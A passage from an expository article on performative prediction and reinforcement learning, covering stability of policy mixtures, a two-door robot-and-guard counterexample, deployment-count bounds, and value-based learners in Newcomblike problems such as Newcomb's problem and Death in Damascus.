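Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs $\epsilon^{-4}$ policy evaluations to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, which is 10,000 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 100 million for $\epsilon=0.01$. For each one, the learner must deploy a policy and wait for the response. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 40 deployments a year, 10,000 evaluations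 would take 250 years. Munro's search for a profitable coupon rule has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

The guarantee also requires the environment to respond smoothly, every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency, and the learner to get a large enough bonus for acting randomly. The theorem's optimum maximizes reward plus this bonus. In the one-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus must have a weight of about 11. The best policy for that objective has $\theta\approx0.496$ and earns 0.501 per step, hardly more than the stable policy. The average reward in this example has a single peak, so the algorithm would probably find $\theta=1/4$ without any bonus, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. In Chen and Huang's simulation, the algorithm reached a higher value than retraining did, whether or not the bonus was counted.

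### Mixtures of policies

These guarantees all assume that a small change in the policy causes a small change in the environment. Decisions with a cutoff break this assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, which provide extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. The students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

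In an extreme version, a school predicts a student's chance of graduating and helps her only if the prediction is at most 1/2. She graduates only with help. If the school predicts 0, she gets help and graduates, so retraining on the latest records changes the prediction to 1. She then gets no help and doesn't graduate, so retraining changes the prediction back to 0. The predictions alternate forever, and no prediction from 0 to 1 is stable.

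A mixture of predictions can be stable. Suppose the school predicts 0.50 half the time and 0.51 half the time. Half of the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, and the average squared error is 0.255. The best single prediction for these outcomes, 0.50, would have an error of 0.25, so the school would gain almost nothing by switching to it. Farina and Perdomo prove that stable mixtures always exist in this kind of prediction problem, as long as the error measure is convex in the model. To find one, the learner can run any online method whose average regret goes to zero and then choose at random among the models it has deployed. Regret is measured against the best single model on the same data, and stability is defined by the same comparison, so the proof needs no assumption about how people respond. In the school example, it is enough to fit each model to all past records instead of only the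 latest ones, and the predictions then stay close to 1/2.

With a general convex error measure, this takes on the order of 10,000 deployments to get within 0.01 of stability. Farina and Perdomo's work on minimal deployments reduces the number to roughly $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ for a model with $d$ parameters, or about 46 for ten parameters, again ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Finding a single stable model is much harder. Anagnostides and colleagues show that once the environment responds strongly enough, this is as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. A stronger penalty can bring a problem back below that threshold, but they warn that it may eliminate the meaningful equilibria, as the penalty of 76,000 did.

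Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that reinforcement learning still needs its sensitivity conditions even with mixtures. In a simple case of the counterexample, a robot must pass two doors in a row, choosing left or right each time. A guard who knows the robot's policy locks either both left doors or both right doors, whichever stops the robot more often.

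With one door, the robot could toss a coin and get through half the time. If the guard locked each side equally often, always going left would also have worked half the time, so the robot would have no reason to change. With two doors, the coin-tossing robot gets through a quarter of the time, and no policy or mixture does better against this guard. But one of the two sides was open in at least half of the rounds, so a robot that always chose that side would have got through at least half the time. Judged by the records, switching to that side therefore always looks better by at least 25 percentage points, but after the switch the guard would lock it. With ten doors, the robot gets through at most 0.1% of the time, while the success rate estimated from the records for always choosing one side is still at least 50%.

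Mixtures do become stable if only the rewards respond, however abruptly, so the instability comes from the response of the transitions. Mandal therefore distinguishes this *global* stability from *local* stability, which is measured by adding up the gains from changing the choice in each state separately, weighted by how often the deployed policies reach that state. The coin-tossing robot is locally stable if the guard locks each side half the time, because the robot gains only by changing its choice at both doors together.

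A learner can reach a locally stable policy however the environment responds. After each deployment, it raises the probability of the actions that did well in the current environment, making larger changes in the states it visited more often. The bound on the possible gain from a local change then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ deployments. With 10 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound falls to 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, after about 35,000 deployments.

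For global stability, Mandal assumes that all transition probabilities stay within $\epsilon_P$ of some fixed reference, measured by the sum of absolute differences. They may jump around within that range. The remaining gap is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon_P=0.01$, this is 9 out of a possible 10, so even a response of 1% makes the guarantee nearly empty. Mandal calls a gap proportional to $\epsilon_P$ unavoidable, but the lower bound in the same example is only about 0.011, and its proof covers only learners with limited data. With 20 actions, the limit is about 8,300 recorded sequences. For a learner with unlimited data, the known lower bound is of order $\epsilon_P^2$, which is smaller still. The real obstacle could be anywhere between these figures and 9.

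A globally stable mixture may still earn less reward than the optimum. In the one-state example, Mandal's algorithm would play $b$ more and more often and end up with a reward of 0.5 per step, just as retraining does.

### Responses to the policy itself

Performative reinforcement learning doesn't specify who responds to a new policy or why. In a leader-follower game, the responding party has a stated goal, so the leader can predict what that party would do under an untried policy. A bank that knows applicants' payoffs can calculate how many files to check, whereas a performative learner would have to try different rates. This calculation can be hard, and Mandal and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best commitment in games with several states is NP-hard. The prediction also fails if people don't pursue the assumed goal, or pursue it less effectively than the model assumes, as the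 Kenyan phone users did. When there are several learners, the other players can act as the changing environment. The guard could be a second player in a game with fixed rules, and Mandal shows that local and global stability can differ in that setting too.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, also don't assume that others respond rationally. Their example is a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. If its makers choose the style at random each day and other drivers don't know which it is, careful driving may look clearly better. Once such cars are common and known to be careful, other drivers cut them off, which makes the cars' journeys longer. A randomised test misses this effect for the same reason that the coupon test missed the customers who waited for a discount.

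Bell and colleagues named these environments after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains a smaller sum. Someone who can predict your policy has put money in the opaque box only if they expected you to leave the transparent one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability $p$, the probability that your policy takes it alone. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking it alone. But a policy's average reward is $5+5p$, so always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5.

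Many reinforcement learning programs are *value-based*, meaning they estimate the future reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its policy converges, the limit must be *ratifiable*. This term, also from decision theory, means that every action the policy takes is the best one given that policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can converge only to that policy, which earns 5. With one state, ratifiable and performatively stable mean the same thing, so an online learner that updates after every step has the same possible end points as one that retrains on whole logs.

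Retraining may also never converge. In Death in Damascus, another of their problems, you choose between two cities, Death picks each city with the same probability as you do, and you earn 10 if you avoid him. Tossing a coin earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from rare experiments, never tosses a coin, so it can't converge to this policy. Over time it may spend half its days in each city and still earn almost nothing, because its choice on any given day is predictable.

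In simulations of a similar problem with unequal rewards, learners found the optimal mixture if they began by choosing more randomly and reduced the randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even these learners never settle on a policy, although a ratifiable one exists. When the learner gets near that policy, its observations lead it to move further away.

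A learner can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that does this and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. With 1 in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one, it made the optimal choice of taking only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. The program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn them. A platform that doesn't know how its users will respond would first have to estimate their responses by deploying different policies.
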